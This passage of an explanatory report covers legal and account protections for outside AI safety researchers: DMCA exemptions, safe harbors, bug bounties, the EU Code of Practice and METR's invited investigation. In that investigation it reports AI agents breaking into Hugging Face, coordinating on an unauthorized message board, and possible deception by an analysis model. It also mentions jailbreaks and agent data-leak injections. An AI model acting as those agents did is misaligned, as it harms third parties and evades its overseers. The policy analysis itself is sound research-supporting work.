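Researchers avoid many of these problems when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. They can then run and study the model on their own computers, as they could a downloaded browser. As of mid-2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the weights of their leading models, while Google and xAI had done so only for less advanced ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). But tests on a downloaded model do not show how well the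 safeguards around a hosted one work.

The table compares the two situations and considers whether a company's promise not to sue would help.

| Obstacle | Studying a CDM in a downloaded browser | Studying a hosted model through an account | Effect of a promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | The main legal risk | An uncertain risk | Removes the company's own claim |
| Terms of service | May ban taking the program apart | Often ban the test itself | Helps only if the promise covers contract claims |
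| Computer-misuse law | Little risk on the researcher's own computer | A possible claim, because the developer owns the computer | Stops the company's suit but not a prosecution |
| A closed account | Does not remove the program | Ends the study | None |
| Hidden internals | The researcher can examine the program, with effort | The researcher sees only what the service returns | None |

### The exemption the Copyright Office refused

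Some researchers first tried to change the law. A 2023 petition to the U.S. Copyright Office proposed exempting research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. The proposal grew to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on such exemptions, said it would support an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

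The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she agreed that AI trustworthiness was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. She wrote that the harms supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself. The Librarian of Congress adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

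Perlmutter's reasoning holds for account suspensions, because an exemption from section 1201 does not restore the account of a researcher suspended for breaking a company's terms. But refusing the exemption also left researchers without a clear defense if a company made a claim under section 1201.

The Copyright Office's planned 2027 renewals will not solve this, because AI trustworthiness research has no exemption to renew, and its supporters would have to win a new one. The general security exemption is of limited use for studying hosted models, because they run on the developer's computers and researchers would need the developer's permission.

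### The proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues had already asked AI companies in March 2024 to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbor protecting researchers from lawsuits and a technical one protecting them from account suspensions. An open letter supporting the idea gathered more than 350 signatures, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue under the DMCA and would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would also waive any terms of service that restricted the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

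Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would let anyone it suspended appeal, and it would restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It could not limit a study merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. These conditions resemble those in W3C's 2017 template, while EFF's covenant had no such conditions. But the company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important condition because Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

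One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people do, so a court could later reject a false claim. This works better for lawsuits than for decisions to block accounts, because a company that sees someone repeatedly asking about weapons has to decide at once whether to block them.

Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways around this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse by those they approved. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. Approval in advance would prevent more interruptions, but they warned that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

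Neither safe harbor would cover crimes. In some countries it is illegal to make a model generate certain images, even as a test, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments for guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) also argued for both kinds of protection and pointed out that companies could offer much of this by contract before any legislature acted.

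### Reporting a flaw that several models share

In 2025 Longpre and many of the same colleagues addressed what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* repeated the call for safe harbors and also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a center to coordinate disclosure. Ruth Appel, a co-author, explained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that a flaw in one system often appears in others built similarly. Telling only one company may therefore leave users of other systems at risk.

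A working version followed in July 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The open-source system is meant to send one report to every developer and database it concerns. They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that each collected different information and had different rules for sharing it. Someone who wanted to warn a dozen organizations might spend a day or more filling out forms. FLARE-AI requires only six answers, with up to 30 if the reporter wants to give more detail.

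At launch, the system could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Anthropic and Google were among the developers consulted during its design, but this did not commit them to fix reported problems or keep reporters' accounts open.

### What companies have adopted

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs for other organizations, offered its customers a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it can cover bias as well as security. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research.

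Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices. The company may not withdraw protection retroactively. These terms are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne cites that line of work as an influence.

HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research gives researchers little protection against losing their accounts. It waives the terms a company might cite when it closes an account, but it doesn't promise to keep the account open or restore it, and it has no appeals process. It also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an employer's hiring tool may need permission from both the employer and the company that supplied the model. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for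 security research by default for new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

Anthropic's own terms are narrower. The bug-bounty policy it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether they made a good-faith effort. Longpre and colleagues had criticized this arrangement two years earlier.

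Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else about a flaw until the company gives written permission. Waiting protects customers while Anthropic repairs a server, but the policy sets no deadline for giving permission, so the company could keep an embarrassing report quiet indefinitely. A later change to the policy would not affect flaws that researchers had already reported.

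Anthropic runs other programs, including bounties for finding weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In 2025, its program for external researchers gave them free API credit, often $1,000. Its standard usage policies still applied, so the credit did not permit any test that those policies prohibited.

In 2024, OpenAI went further than most AI companies. After seeing a draft of the safe-harbor proposal, it extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. In March 2026, it began paying for reports of safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For example, a report can qualify if it shows that an outsider can plant text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data at least half the time.

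OpenAI left general jailbreaks out of the public program but said it periodically ran private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Researchers have to apply to join them. OpenAI has good reason to limit who searches for dangerous biological information, but this also lets it choose who may test one of its most important safeguards. The announcement contained no rules on publication and no promise about lawsuits or accounts.

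The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, reports that Meta's bounties now cover catastrophic risks. OpenAI led the risk-assessment category, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers, but received only a C+. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed. These grades combine internal and external testing, so they do not show which company best protects uninvited researchers.

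### The promise in the EU's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes beyond these policies by covering both lawsuits and accounts. Measure 3.5 says companies will not take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Closing an evaluator's account over a critical report would presumably count as technical retaliation.

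The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law, and they limit and delete any they come across.
- They do not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten the company or others.
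- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure may not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The company can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. An evaluator can therefore cite a deadline, whereas Anthropic's bounty policy sets none for flaws in its infrastructure.

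Under the Code, companies also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free use of their most capable released models, and of versions with fewer safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment. But each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. The Code therefore clearly protects evaluators the company has accepted, but it is much less certain that it protects a customer who finds a flaw without asking first.

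A separate part of the Code requires outside evaluation when companies assess a model's most serious risks. The drafters discussed dropping this requirement, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that they kept it. A company can go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, or if it has shown that the model is comparably safe, as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains. Outside evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

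The companies that made this promise include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta. The European Commission can consider whether they have kept it when enforcing the AI Act. An evaluator who loses an account can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code gives the evaluator no obvious right to sue. The ban on retaliation appears in the Code, not in the AI Act.

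The table sets the Code beside the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and HackerOne.

| Policy | Acts covered | Conditions | Publication | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | Finding flaws in infrastructure and code | Go no further than needed to prove the flaw and keep no data; Anthropic alone judges good faith | After Anthropic's written confirmation, with no deadline | No promise |
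| OpenAI's safety bounty, March 2026 | Reporting certain agent failures, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account controls | Reports on agents' other harmful actions must show plausible and material harm | No rule in the announcement | No promise in the announcement |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor, January 2026 | Good-faith testing for any flaw in the adopter's own AI system | Avoid harm, report to the company and use the results mainly for safety | No rule in the statement | Lifts interfering terms but does not promise to keep accounts open |
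| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Testing and publication by independent external evaluators | The five conditions above | Usually within 30 business days | No technical retaliation |

### Access by invitation

Outside researchers can't answer some questions with an ordinary user account, however well the law protects them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outsider needed the agents' internal records to find out why. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine them.

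METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate seven agreed questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation, including one question that OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

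Within these limits, OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. OpenAI also gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the material, but METR did not accept payment.

The visit was originally meant to last two days and cover about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, findings that no researcher with an ordinary account could have established.

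OpenAI still controlled important parts of the evidence. The team could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The team had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. METR warned that the model made mistakes and said it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

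OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 such passages, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR stated at the front of the published report that OpenAI had not removed anything else important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted it in the text.

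That statement is valuable because METR was free to say if an important omission remained. But METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A promise not to sue would not have removed this pressure, because METR was worried about losing future access.

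A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

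*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, suggests writing legal protection into agreements with evaluators who work inside a company. It argues that this would make evaluators less likely to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. Adding this protection would also make the agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate, which could be hard on small nonprofits.

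A company can change its access terms when partners or the public object. Anthropic at first required partners in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its Mythos cybersecurity model, to keep their findings within the program. In May 2026 it let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). The partners were using the model to find flaws in other software, not to audit Anthropic, but Anthropic's control of access had still allowed it to restrict what they could publish.

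### EFF's covenant rewritten for AI models

EFF's 2016 covenant protected people who broke a lock, published software that did not follow the standard or disclosed a flaw. The version below adapts those acts to AI. It is a hypothetical illustration, and no organization has proposed or endorsed it. A company would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for:

1. Testing its model, including by getting past the safeguards.
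2. Publishing software that works with the model without the company's approval, such as a tool that measures its errors.
3. Publishing or disclosing a flaw in the model or its safeguards.

EFF's covenant waived only anti-circumvention claims, so companies could still sue for breach of contract. That would be little help to AI researchers, whose main legal problem is often the terms of service. This version therefore also waives contract and computer-misuse claims over the listed acts.

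Suppose a university researcher tests a hiring model for bias by submitting 10,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicants' names and comparing the scores. The promise covers the test and any software the researcher publishes so that others can repeat it. Keeping the researcher's account open matters most here, because a suspension after 3,000 applications could ruin the study. The company could still charge its normal price and limit the rate of requests to protect its service.

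The results would give attackers little help, so there is no strong reason to make the researcher wait before publishing. But if an employer runs the hiring system on its own website, the developer's promise does not bind the employer, so the researcher would need the employer's agreement or a separate account with the developer.

The promise is too broad when a researcher discovers a reliable way to make a model give dangerous advice about biological weapons, because the third clause would protect the researcher even if they published full instructions on the first day. Users can turn off a CDM when someone publishes a flaw in it, but people cannot protect themselves from a weapon by giving up a chatbot, and the same method may work on other companies' models.

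A better version would protect researchers who immediately announce that a safeguard has failed and how serious the failure is. It would protect publication of the details only after the affected companies had been given a fixed period of notice, and it could exclude the most dangerous details. An independent reviewer should decide which details to exclude, because the company has an interest in hiding its failures and the researcher in publishing them. Even a general warning might encourage attackers to look for the flaw, but without one the public would have to trust the company's claims about its safeguards.

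A competitor could also abuse the promise by collecting millions of the model's answers, using them to train a rival model and describing every question as a test. Because the AI version waives contract claims, it would protect that competitor more than EFF's text protected makers of rival players.

The company could keep its legal claims against anyone who used the answers to build a competing product. HackerOne's statement similarly lists such use among conduct that may not count as good faith. An academic could still train a small model on the answers to study how bias passes from one model to another, as long as the model did not become a rival product.

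This exception would resolve a lawsuit more easily than prevent a mistaken suspension. The bias researcher and the competitor both send many automated questions, and the company may have to act before it knows what either will do with the answers. If a university had approved the bias study in advance, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, the university could tell the company which account belonged to the researcher.
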